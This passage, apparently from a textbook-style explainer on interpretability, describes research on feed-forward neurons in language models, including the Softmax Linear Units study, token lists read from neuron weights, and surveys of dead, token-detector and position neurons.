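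If the lists describe what neurons do, someone who has read only the lists should be able to change the model's behaviour predictably. Geva and colleagues tried this with toxic language. In under five minutes, they picked ten GPT-2 neurons whose lists contained words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. A filter that blocked banned words reduced it only to 46.9%. The intervention also raised perplexity from 21.7 to 25.3, which means the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The choice of neurons mattered, because using ten that an automatic toxicity scorer had rated as harmless reduced the toxic share only to 52.7%.

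### Reading the input weights

A neuron's input weights can also be compared with the unembedding matrix, though with less justification. The comparison makes sense for output weights because the model eventually multiplies the residual stream by that matrix. Input weights are applied to the stream in the middle of the model. If the stream there already resembles a guess about the next token, the input weights should also be readable as a list of tokens.

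Dar, Geva and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022). For neuron 400 in layer 21 of the 24-layer model, both lists consist almost entirely of the names of months and their abbreviations. The neuron apparently fires when the stream already points towards a month, and then pushes it further in that direction. But the two lists shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens in only about 5% of neurons, and the researchers drew their published examples from that group.

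A useful neuron might read one thing and write another, so a mismatch between the two doesn't make it meaningless. Gerstner and Schütze compared the weights directly, without turning them into token lists, in 12 gated models such as Llama and Gemma. They measured the cosine similarity between each neuron's linear input weights and its output weights, which is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The median was positive in the early-middle layers of all 12 models and negative at the end. They call neurons that add more of what they detect "enrichment" neurons, and those that remove it "depletion" neurons. For example, a depletion neuron that detects "review" as the likely next word would push the stream away from "review".

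Gating complicates the key-value picture because it gives each neuron two keys. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron whose linear weights detect "review" and whose gate detects that a verb should come next. The neuron strengthens or weakens "review" only if a verb is expected. They also found many neurons whose two sets of input weights are nearly at right angles but seem to represent the same concept, a pattern they call double checking.

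*MemoryLLM* (2026) raises a more basic objection to the key-value account. A memory is easy to study when its queries are known, but each query to a feed-forward layer is a residual vector that mixes the current token with context from all the earlier layers. People can read the text that produced the vector, but they can't interpret the vector directly. The paper proposes a new architecture whose feed-forward layers receive only the token's identity, so there is one possible query per vocabulary entry. This makes the lookup interpretable by design, but it doesn't make ordinary models easier to interpret.

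### Splitting a neuron's weights into channels

A single list of tokens also works badly for a neuron with several roles, because one vector mixes the roles together. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes ROTATE, a method that is meant to separate them using only the model's weights.

The method relies on kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values. For the scores $z$ that a weight vector gives to all the tokens in the vocabulary, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

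$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3.$$

Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 0. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 score 10 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is 95. Avrahamy and colleagues tested this measure on neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and than 95% in OLMo-7B. In a newer OLMo model, kurtosis was near zero before training, rose sharply early on, and ended up highest in the middle and final layers.

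To split a neuron's weight vector $w$, ROTATE searches for a rotated copy $v$ that has high kurtosis but still points in a similar direction. It does so by minimizing

$$-\lambda \log(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(z)) + 1 - \cos(w, v),$$

where $z$ now holds the scores of $v$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight kurtosis gets. (The "rotation" is technically a reflection, which worked just as well.) The result is one "vocabulary channel". The method then hides the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that it can't find the same channel again, and repeats the search 50 times.

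Avrahamy and colleagues tested the method on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, using the gate weights. A language model described each channel based on its top tokens and the texts that matched it best. For the faithfulness score, a language model wrote 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that did not, and the channel passed if the neuron fired significantly more strongly on the texts that fit. For completeness, a judge model saw a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description from five options.

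The comparison method uses sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent a model's activations with a few active units from a large set. The table shows the better of two versions in each case.

| Model and layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | Autoencoder | Random | Completeness: ROTATE | Autoencoder | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
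| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

ROTATE did better in every comparison, but more than half of the channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. Also, the autoencoders' developers had trained them on the residual stream rather than for decomposing neurons.

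Ordinary token lists did far worse. On 20 Gemma neurons, the researchers took consecutive batches of 50 tokens from the list and treated each batch as a channel. Faithfulness was 0.10 and completeness 4%, both below chance. This counts against reading a gated neuron's input weights as a simple list, but it doesn't contradict the 2022 results, which concerned output weights. In a separate check on 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the ordinary list.

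Removing channels from a neuron's weights supports the claim that each channel does a separate job. Removing a channel from the gate weights pushed the neuron's response to texts matching that channel towards zero and hardly changed its response to other texts. The researchers then removed channels from the output weights and had the model put the resulting vector into words. The removed channel's tokens became 87% to 90% rarer, while removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more common.

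Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma, a gated neuron, promotes different words depending on the sign of its activation, so a single list of its top tokens would miss one of its roles. The channels in its input weights include one for "negative" and "positive" and another for "until". On a line of code full of comparisons and minus signs, its activation is 2.76, and its output weights promote words such as "negative" and "positive". On a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817", its activation is −4.53, and its output weights promote "wasn't", "didn't", "until" and "waiting".

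ROTATE can only find roles that show up as groups of tokens. Neurons that track a token's position or adjust the model's confidence may have no such groups, and the researchers say such neurons are outside the method's scope.

### The " an" neuron

Researchers can also start from a prediction and look for the neuron responsible for it. Miller and Neo did this at a hackathon, where they asked how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the word after the article, which the model has not produced yet.

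They used GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, numbered from 0. Their prompt described picking a pear from a pear tree, then ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave the token " an" (with a leading space) a probability of 64%. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", " a" became more likely than " an".

To find where the difference arose, they used activation patching. They saved the model's activations on the apple prompt, ran the lemon prompt, and replaced one activation at a time with its saved value. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a". The effect of a patch is then

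$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{lemon}}}{\Delta_{\text{apple}} - \Delta_{\text{lemon}}},$$

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the preference for " an".

Feed-forward layers 0 and 31 stood out. Layer 0 matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, so Miller and Neo focused on layer 31 and patched its 5,120 neurons one by one. Neuron 892 alone restored 50% of the difference. Patching the entire layer restored 49%, so the other neurons added nothing overall.

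The neuron's output weights explain its effect. Their dot product with the vector for " an" is higher than with the vector for any other token, and no other neuron in the model has a higher dot product with " an". The tokens with the next-highest dot products include " An", "an" and " Ancients", so the neuron seems to promote tokens with similar spelling more than tokens with similar meaning.

One pair of prompts could be a special case, so Miller and Neo also ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The more strongly neuron 892 fired, the more often the model predicted " an", and at the highest activations " an" was always the top prediction. The model made that prediction only about 1,500 times, although " an" occurred 12,000 times in the text. This may be why a suitable prompt was so hard to find.

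The same approach was less successful with other neurons. The output weights of neuron 1921 in layer 28 suggested that it was a " though" neuron, but its activation was only loosely related to how often the model predicted " though". The neuron also promoted " however". Miller and Neo then searched for neuron-token pairs in which the neuron promotes that token far more than any other, and no other neuron promotes the token nearly as much. In the five clearest pairs, the neuron's activation tracked the model's prediction of the token well.

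The " an" neuron's output is therefore well understood, but its input is less so. The patching results suggest that attention in layer 26 brings information about "apple" to the final word of the prompt, five layers before neuron 892 fires. Miller and Neo did not work out how the model uses that information to determine that the next noun will start with a vowel.

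## What did the Softmax Linear Units experiment of 2022 find?

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found that a different activation function makes more of a language model's neurons look interpretable, with almost no loss in performance. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons with an obvious theme rose from about 35% to about 60%. But a further change, made to restore performance, may have pushed other features into activations too small to notice, and the researchers later lost confidence in the test that produced these percentages.

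### The problem they faced

The study came from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Its researchers had already worked out how small transformers without feed-forward layers make their predictions by multiplying the matrices together, which let them skip the activations in between. This doesn't work for a feed-forward layer, because it applies an activation function between its two matrices. Understanding the layer therefore requires finding out what its activations represent. The researchers compare a model's parameters to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables, because a line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what its variables hold.

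"Softmax Linear Units" reports almost no progress in interpreting the feed-forward layers of ordinary models. Many neurons were polysemantic, and the first feed-forward layer was hard to interpret in every model the researchers tried. They suspected that superposition was the cause. They tried to train a model with less superposition because they expected this to be easier than untangling the features of a finished model.

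If superposition helps a model, a change that discourages it should make the model worse. The experiment was therefore a test of the superposition hypothesis as well as an attempt to make neurons more readable.

### An activation function that makes neurons compete

The comparison models used GELU, which is close to $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The sigmoid function turns a single number into a fraction between 0 and 1, so GELU scales each neuron's input by a fraction that depends on that neuron alone. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with softmax, which turns a whole list of numbers into fractions that sum to 1. They called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

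$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x * \mathrm{softmax}(x), \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs to the layer's neurons, one number per neuron, and $*$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The study illustrates the function with a layer of four neurons.

| Input | Softmax fractions | SoLU output | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | 0.476, 0.024, 0.476, 0.024 | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
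| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.948, 0.017, 0.017, 0.017 | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.25 each | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | unchanged |

In the first row, large inputs suppress small ones. The inputs differ by a factor of 4 and the outputs by a factor of 80. Neuroscientists call this kind of competition lateral inhibition.

The other two rows show why SoLU favours features that sit on one neuron. For a fairer comparison, take two inputs of length 4, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2). SoLU turns the first into (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A feature with its own neuron keeps nearly all of its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of it. Training should therefore tend to give important features their own neurons.

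This pressure applies both when one feature is spread over two neurons and when two features have a neuron each. The input (4, 4, 0, 0) could represent either, and SoLU roughly halves the two active values. The effect also depends on the number of neurons, and a real layer has thousands instead of four. If 4,095 other neurons have an input of 0, a neuron with an input of 4 keeps only about 1.3% of it, and it needs an input of about 8.3 to keep half. In the larger models, several processors shared each layer, so the researchers applied the softmax within groups of neurons. In informal checks, this made little difference.

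### The cost and its repair

In preliminary experiments, SoLU made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models predicted text only about as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. This loss in performance was greater for larger models.

The researchers found that they could remove the penalty by adding a LayerNorm, a standard rescaling step, right after SoLU. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, breaks LayerNorm into four operations. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant to each. The function in most of the experiments was therefore

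$$f(x) = \mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)).$$

Elhage and colleagues trained models with this function, ranging from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters, and compared each with a GELU model of the same size. Every SoLU model performed like a GELU model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. The loss usually differed by no more than 0.01 nats, compared with a total loss of between 1.6 and 3 nats. At 50 billion parameters, the SoLU model performed like a GELU model 1% larger, a difference too small to distinguish from noise.

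The researchers also ran seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, because a model with a good average loss can still be weak in one area. SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and GELU at TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but neither was better overall. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%. The researchers had not tuned any training settings for SoLU, so the comparison may slightly understate its performance.

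Equal performance mattered because the largest models cost millions of dollars to train, and the researchers doubted that companies would pay millions more for a model that was equally good but easier to study.

A later test suggests that models with equal scores can still differ internally. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) used a trainable linear map to join the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. The loss stays low if the later layers can use the vectors from the early ones. They tested pairs of SoLU and GELU models with three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters. At every layer they tried, feeding SoLU vectors into a GELU model gave a higher loss than the reverse. They conjecture that SoLU reduces how much useful information a layer can hold.

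The evidence for this is suggestive at best. SoLU models were also easier to join to copies of themselves than GELU models were, so part of the asymmetry may come from how easily the linear map trains. Brown and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for much larger models.

### How the repair may let shared features back in

The researchers had added LayerNorm because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. They came to suspect that it also undid part of what SoLU was meant to do. The four-neuron layer shows why, if we ignore LayerNorm's learned weights and constants.

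| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |

In the first row, the four numbers average about 0.18 after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts this average, which leaves 0.18 twice and −0.18 twice. It then divides by the standard deviation, which is also 0.18, to give (1, 1, −1, −1). The same steps give the same result for the larger numbers in the second row. SoLU had made the weak pattern less than a fifth as large as the strong one, and LayerNorm removed that difference.

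LayerNorm also removes the advantage that SoLU gives a feature represented by a single neuron. After SoLU, the vector in the last row is about seven times as long as the one in the first row. After LayerNorm, both have length 2. A feature spread over many neurons can therefore pass through SoLU as small activations, which LayerNorm scales back up to full size if no other feature dominates the layer at that moment. Elhage and colleagues describe this as smuggling superposition through.

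The algebra makes the same point. The denominator in the softmax is one number for the whole layer, and LayerNorm cancels any such factor:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}\!\left(\frac{x * e^{x}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}\right) = \mathrm{LN}(x * e^{x}).$$

If we ignore the tiny constant that LayerNorm uses to avoid dividing by zero, a model trained with $x * e^x$ in place of SoLU would make exactly the same predictions. The denominator only changes the numbers a researcher sees between SoLU and LayerNorm. Some pressure to represent features with single neurons remains, because $e^x$ still magnifies large inputs. With the input (4, 1, 4, 1), the large values are still about 80 times the small ones before LayerNorm.

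In the study, neuron activations are the values before LayerNorm, but the output weights multiply the values after it. A neuron's activation therefore no longer determines how much the neuron adds to the residual stream. With the input (1, 1, 0, 0), the first neuron's activation is 0.37, and its value after LayerNorm is 1. With the input (2.7, 4.5, 0, 0), its activation is almost the same, 0.38, but its value after LayerNorm is −0.42 because the second neuron's activation is much larger.

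The researchers took the results as evidence for superposition, because performance fell when they discouraged features from sharing neurons and recovered when LayerNorm made sharing possible again. They called this evidence circumstantial, which seems right, since LayerNorm may also have helped for the reason they first had in mind, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### The blinded test

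Establishing what one neuron does can take a long time. In an image-recognition model, another team needed two papers and seven kinds of evidence for a handful of neurons that detect curves. Elhage and colleagues wanted to compare hundreds of neurons, so they measured something easier, whether a neuron suggests a plausible explanation after a quick look. The test worked as follows:

1. Pick neurons at random. They took 60 from the SoLU model and 60 from the GELU model at each of five sizes: 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers.
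2. Collect text. For each neuron, they gathered about 20 snippets, each a few paragraphs long, that included tokens on which it fired strongly. Red shading marked how strongly it fired on each token.
3. Hide the source. The judges saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each one came from.
4. Judge. A judge spent one to two minutes on each neuron, and marked it interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The instructions gave the word "apple" and phrases about music as examples.

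This gave 600 neurons. The researchers added 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, to see how much of any improvement came from LayerNorm. Three of the study's own authors judged the neurons.

| Model | Without SoLU | With SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |
| 16 layers, extra LayerNorm only | about halfway between the two | – |

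The improvement in models of up to 40 layers is unlikely to be due to chance. With 60 neurons in each group, a difference of 25 percentage points is nearly three times its standard error, and the researchers saw a similar gap at all four model sizes.

In the 64-layer model, however, 33% and 42% of 60 neurons are 20 and 25 neurons, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The test therefore can't distinguish a small benefit from none in this model, the largest. The researchers did not know why the benefit shrank at the size that mattered most to them. One of their guesses was that neurons in large models represent more sophisticated things, which a judge can't recognize in two minutes. If so, the neurons might still be interpretable given more time. Another was that something about very deep models, or how they train, weakens SoLU's effect.

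The LayerNorm control suggests that SoLU accounts for only about half of the improvement, with LayerNorm alone giving the other half. This split is rough because it is based on a single model and 60 neurons. The control also suggests that LayerNorm, the step suspected of hiding features, makes neurons look more interpretable even without SoLU.

One judge found a much larger effect than the other two, marking about 20% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons as interpretable, compared with about 40% and 60% for the others. After the researchers revealed which neurons were which, they concluded that this judge had been stricter and less willing to overlook weak firings. A stricter standard might show a bigger benefit from SoLU, but they hesitated to conclude this from one person's ratings.

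The disagreement also points to a weakness in the blinding. The softmax shrinks a neuron's activation wherever other neurons fire strongly, which could leave fewer faintly shaded tokens in a SoLU neuron's snippets. The shading alone might then have made these neurons look cleaner, or even have hinted at which model they came from. As shown above, a model with $x * e^x$ would make exactly the same predictions but have different activations before LayerNorm, so it could get a different score on this test.

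A judge who looks only briefly may miss a correct explanation that takes ten minutes to find, or accept one that more evidence would refute. The snippets also contained few counterexamples. For example, a judge might think a neuron fires on phrases about music when it fires only on phrases about opera, because the judge sees only texts on which it fires and none about symphonies.

### The "left/right" neuron, before and after LayerNorm

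If LayerNorm lets shared features through, a neuron that seems to have one clear meaning before LayerNorm should seem less clear after it, especially where the neuron fires weakly. To check this, the researchers compared examples from before and after LayerNorm, drawn from a neuron's whole range of activations and not only the strongest. For the neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more of the examples after LayerNorm did not fit the apparent meaning.

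One researcher then did a rough count for a single neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts, such as "left arm". The researcher sorted about a thousand examples from before and after LayerNorm by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm.

Smuggling should produce this pattern. On unrelated text where no neuron in the layer fires strongly, LayerNorm scales up every small activation, including this neuron's. The count was informal, though, and the researcher knew which examples came from which side. Elhage and colleagues warned that this may have biased the result but thought the difference was too striking to be an illusion.

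"Softmax Linear Units" suggests that a SoLU layer has two tiers of features. Upper-tier features line up with single neurons and dominate the activations whenever they are present. Lower-tier features are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no upper-tier feature is active. Someone who looks only at SoLU activations would see the upper tier and might wrongly conclude that there are no other features. The researchers suspected that the lower tier was essential to the model's performance and harder to study than the features of an ordinary model.

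An outside attempt to find the second tier did not find it. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the SoLU study, had listed smuggling as an open problem and proposed several tests in *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition* (2023). Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, tried them at a hackathon on a one-layer SoLU model that Nanda had trained. In one test, they took the smallest 10% of activations before LayerNorm, removed the corresponding values after it, and measured how much the loss changed. If these neurons carried hidden features, some of the changes should have been surprisingly large, but no group of unusually large changes stood out.

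Bagiński and colleagues also looked for positions in the text where the layer mattered a lot although no single neuron stood out. LayerNorm did not scale these positions up more than random ones. They reported no compelling evidence of smuggling and left the question open. Their null result is weak evidence against smuggling, because they used a small set of machine-written prompts and had not carefully checked their results. Removing small activations one at a time is also a poor way to find a feature whose effect depends on hundreds of them together. The smuggling hypothesis has a sound mathematical basis and one informal observation in its favour, but it has not been thoroughly tested.

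### What the strongest examples leave out

After publication, Elhage and colleagues added a note to the study saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. The snippets on which a neuron fires most strongly show only whether it has one meaning at strong activations. The researchers had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at strong activations would usually have one at weaker activations too, but further experiments made them doubt it.

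Suppose a neuron reaches an activation of 10 on LaTeX commands, and 2 on river names, phone numbers and lines of poetry. The 20 snippets that activate it most strongly all contain LaTeX, so it passes the 80% rule. But if the weak activations are a hundred times as common as the strong ones, about 99% of the text that activates the neuron has nothing to do with LaTeX.

The problem is worse for designs such as SoLU that aim to make strong activations clean. An ordinary neuron's strongest examples may be a fair sample of what it does. But SoLU shrinks weak activations relative to strong ones, so unrelated features can remain in the part of the range that the judges never saw. The researchers concluded that the measure is probably a poor guide for designing models whose neurons each have one meaning. The Gemma 3 comparison in the first section showed a similar gap.

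*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic follow-up with some of the same authors, judged units on examples from their whole range of activations. It also questioned the idea behind SoLU. The team had trained models in which only one neuron per layer could be active at a time. This makes superposition impossible, because a feature can't be spread over several neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

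They explain this with a toy model that has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. The text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Only one is present at a time, and each has a different correct next token.

- If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly. In the other three quarters of cases it has to guess among three tokens, so the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$.
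- If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

The neuron with two meanings gives the lower loss, so training favours it. Competition between neurons doesn't prevent this, because A and B never compete. For example, the layer could produce (4, 0, 0, 0) for both LaTeX and river names, and SoLU would leave it almost unchanged in each case.

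The argument applies only when a model has fewer neurons than features. If the toy model had one neuron for each of its four features, its loss would be zero and no neuron would need two meanings. Bricken and colleagues believe that real language models do have more features than neurons. They concluded that changing the architecture can't produce a language model whose neurons all have one meaning, at least with the usual training objective, and turned to separating the features of trained models instead.

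That is a stronger goal than the one SoLU met. The 2022 study showed that two models can predict text equally well even when one has more neurons with a recognizable theme, at least when those neurons fire strongly. The researchers cared more about this result than about SoLU itself, because it suggested that developers could choose designs that are easier to study. They still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them identify many neurons they could not make sense of before, including some in the first layer, even if other features became harder to find. But they did not think readable neurons would be enough, because large models have millions of neurons and explaining each one separately would not explain the model as a whole.

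SoLU proved more useful in research than in deployed models. Nanda trained pairs of small models, one SoLU and one GELU, with the same starting weights and order of training data so that other researchers could compare them. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which describes an automatic method for mapping the text patterns that activate a neuron, used a six-layer SoLU model because its neurons should be easier to interpret. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) counts this choice of model as a limitation of the method, since SoLU transformers are uncommon. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists smuggling as SoLU's main limitation and gives it as a reason to constrain the connections throughout a network instead of the activations in one layer.

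## What do individual neurons respond to, from the first layer to the last?

Neurons in the first layers of a language model mostly respond to particular words and short phrases. Neurons in the middle layers respond more to topics and abstract properties, and many in the last layers are easiest to describe by the tokens they promote or suppress. Researchers have seen versions of this pattern in several model families. The pattern covers only the neurons that people can label, which were about a third of the neurons from ordinary models in the blinded SoLU test.

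### The base64 neuron

A neuron's label is easiest to check in a one-layer model, because no later layer can use the neuron's output. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in their one-layer SoLU model that seems to fire exactly on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data with 64 characters (upper- and lowercase letters, the ten digits and two symbols). The word "cat" becomes "Y2F0" in base64. Long base64 strings often appear in web addresses and look like random letters in mixed case.

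The neuron's base64 label came from the texts on which it fired most strongly. The output weights provided a second check, because in a one-layer model they show every token that a neuron promotes or suppresses. This neuron raises the logits of mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words and lowers those of common English words. In effect, it makes the model more likely to predict that base64 text will continue with more base64.

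The two checks support each other because the first uses text and the second uses only weights. The extra LayerNorm in SoLU models weakens the second check a little, because it makes the size of the neuron's effect on the output also depend on the other neurons in the layer. Neither check shows that the neuron stays inactive on all other inputs.

The same model has a neuron for text in capital letters and one for a number followed by a comma, as in "12,500".

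### Joining tokens early, splitting words late

The examples in the next table come from Elhage and colleagues' larger SoLU models, which have 16 to 64 layers.

| Part of the model | Fires on | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Early | "ing" after "Trend" | Represents the word "Trending" |
| Early | " Trump" after " Donald" | Represents the full name |
| Early | "left" after a backslash | Represents a LaTeX command |
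| Early | "die" in German, Dutch or Afrikaans (one neuron each) | Represents the word in that language |
| Early | "<" in Python, chat logs or web markup (separate neurons) | Represents the symbol in that setting |
| Middle | Numbers that count people | Represents an abstract property |
| Late | "st", as the start of "stragglers" | Promotes "rag" |
| Late | "n", as the start of "nappies" | Promotes "app" |

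The researchers call the early neurons' role de-tokenization. A tokenizer often cuts text in places unrelated to meaning, and the early neurons seem to put the pieces back together. They also separate meanings that share a token. For example, none of the three "die" neurons fires on the English verb.

Before a neuron can do this, attention has to bring in the other half of the word. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for this step in the first attention layer of GPT-2, using only its weights. They calculated how strongly each token would attend to every other token if position played no role. For "tarian", the top match in one head is "Liber". For " Jackson", the top three in another head are " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". On average, that second head ranks a token that forms a known pair with the current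 one above other tokens 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Four of the twelve heads do worse than chance, so only some heads seem suited to this step. They also found a bias towards nearby tokens. Their analysis explains how the pieces could come together but does not cover the neurons that would respond to the combination.

Late neurons turn words back into tokens. A model that already represents the word "stragglers" still has to output it one token at a time. A neuron that fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely as the next token handles one of these steps. Since "st" begins many other words, the neuron also has to depend on the word the model is about to write. Elhage and colleagues compare such a neuron to an extra vocabulary entry that is available only in certain contexts.

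The middle-layer neuron for counting people can't use the noun that follows a number, because the model reads from left to right. When the model reaches "three" in "three nurses", it has not seen "nurses". The neuron must rely on earlier words, as in "the crash killed three", or on the model's prediction of the next word. Other middle-layer neurons fit no obvious category. One seems to help the model read the columns of tables drawn with plain text characters.

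Elhage and colleagues chose these examples while browsing and did not compare them with neurons in ordinary models. They called the pattern across layers very preliminary and said they were not highly confident in most of the individual labels.

### Neuron splitting and neuron families

When Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models of different sizes, they found several cases where one neuron in a small model seemed to correspond to multiple, more specific neurons in a larger one. They call this neuron splitting. For example, a small model had a neuron for hexadecimal numbers, while a larger model had separate neurons for particular characters in those numbers, such as "3". Similarly, a small model had one neuron for tokens that look English but are German in context, while a larger model had neurons for single tokens of this kind, such as "die" in German.

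The researchers trained each model separately, so no neuron literally splits. They matched neurons across models by what the neurons seem to respond to, and did not study the pattern in detail. A simple explanation is that a larger model has enough neurons for each common special case to have its own.

Many of the resulting neurons belong to neuron families, which are sets of neurons that do the same thing for different values of some parameter. In image models, several neurons may detect the same curve at different angles, and grouping such neurons can make a circuit up to 50 times simpler to describe. The early SoLU layers have a family with the template "token X in language Y", so twenty ambiguous tokens in three languages could take up to sixty neurons, which are much easier to understand through the template than one by one.

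### Dead neurons, token detectors and position neurons

Surveys of ordinary models give a better idea of how common such neurons are. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) counted neurons in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron's activation is either zero or positive, and the researchers only had to record which.

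In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired: their activations stayed at zero on over 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics, legal text and other material. Larger models had more of these "dead" neurons, and their other neurons fired less often. Only the first half of each model had a substantial share of dead neurons.

Some of them may respond only to rare patterns. A pattern that occurs once in 100 million tokens has only about an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of 20 million. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly represent words and short phrases, which are few enough that many get their own neurons and some neurons are left over, while later layers represent many more concepts than they have neurons. This explanation fits the counts, but the study did not test it directly.

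The researchers then searched the first half of each model for token detectors. A neuron had to pass two main tests:

- one to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations
- it fires at least 95% of the time that any of these tokens appears.

The second test makes this stronger evidence than a list of top-activating examples, because it also counts cases where the token appears but the neuron does not activate. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million neurons. Most of these detectors respond to variants of one word that differ in capitalization or ending. No single layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover more than 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that the layers below do not. Detectors for two- and three-token phrases follow the same pattern.

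Besides promoting likely next tokens, over 80% of the token detectors unexpectedly have output weights that point away from the token that triggers them. The residual stream starts as a representation of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one. These neurons actively remove the current token, rather than leaving later additions to obscure it gradually. They resemble the depletion neurons that Gerstner and Schütze later described in gated models.

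A third group responds to where a token is in the text. For each neuron, Voita and colleagues measured the mutual information between its firing and the token's position:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \ln\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\ln\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

Here $f_p$ is how often the neuron fires at position $p$, $f$ is how often it fires overall, and $T$ is 2,048, the length of the texts. If position makes no difference, $I$ is zero. A neuron that fires 60% of the time in the first half of a text and 40% in the second scores 0.02, and one with rates of 70% and 30% scores 0.08. The researchers set the threshold for a position neuron at 0.05, so only the second would count as one.

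Some position neurons act almost like switches, turning on and off at particular positions. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons each fire on their own set of position ranges, whatever the text is about. Together they cover every position, and none is redundant. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more have no neurons that alternate in this way. Their position neurons follow looser patterns, such as firing only after a certain position. Voita and colleagues see position neurons as an exception to the key-value account, since they match no textual pattern and their output weights don't seem to favour any meaningful set of tokens.

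The 350-million-parameter OPT model has no dead neurons and few specialized ones. It differs from the other OPT models in where it applies LayerNorm, so these counts may not hold for models with other designs.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

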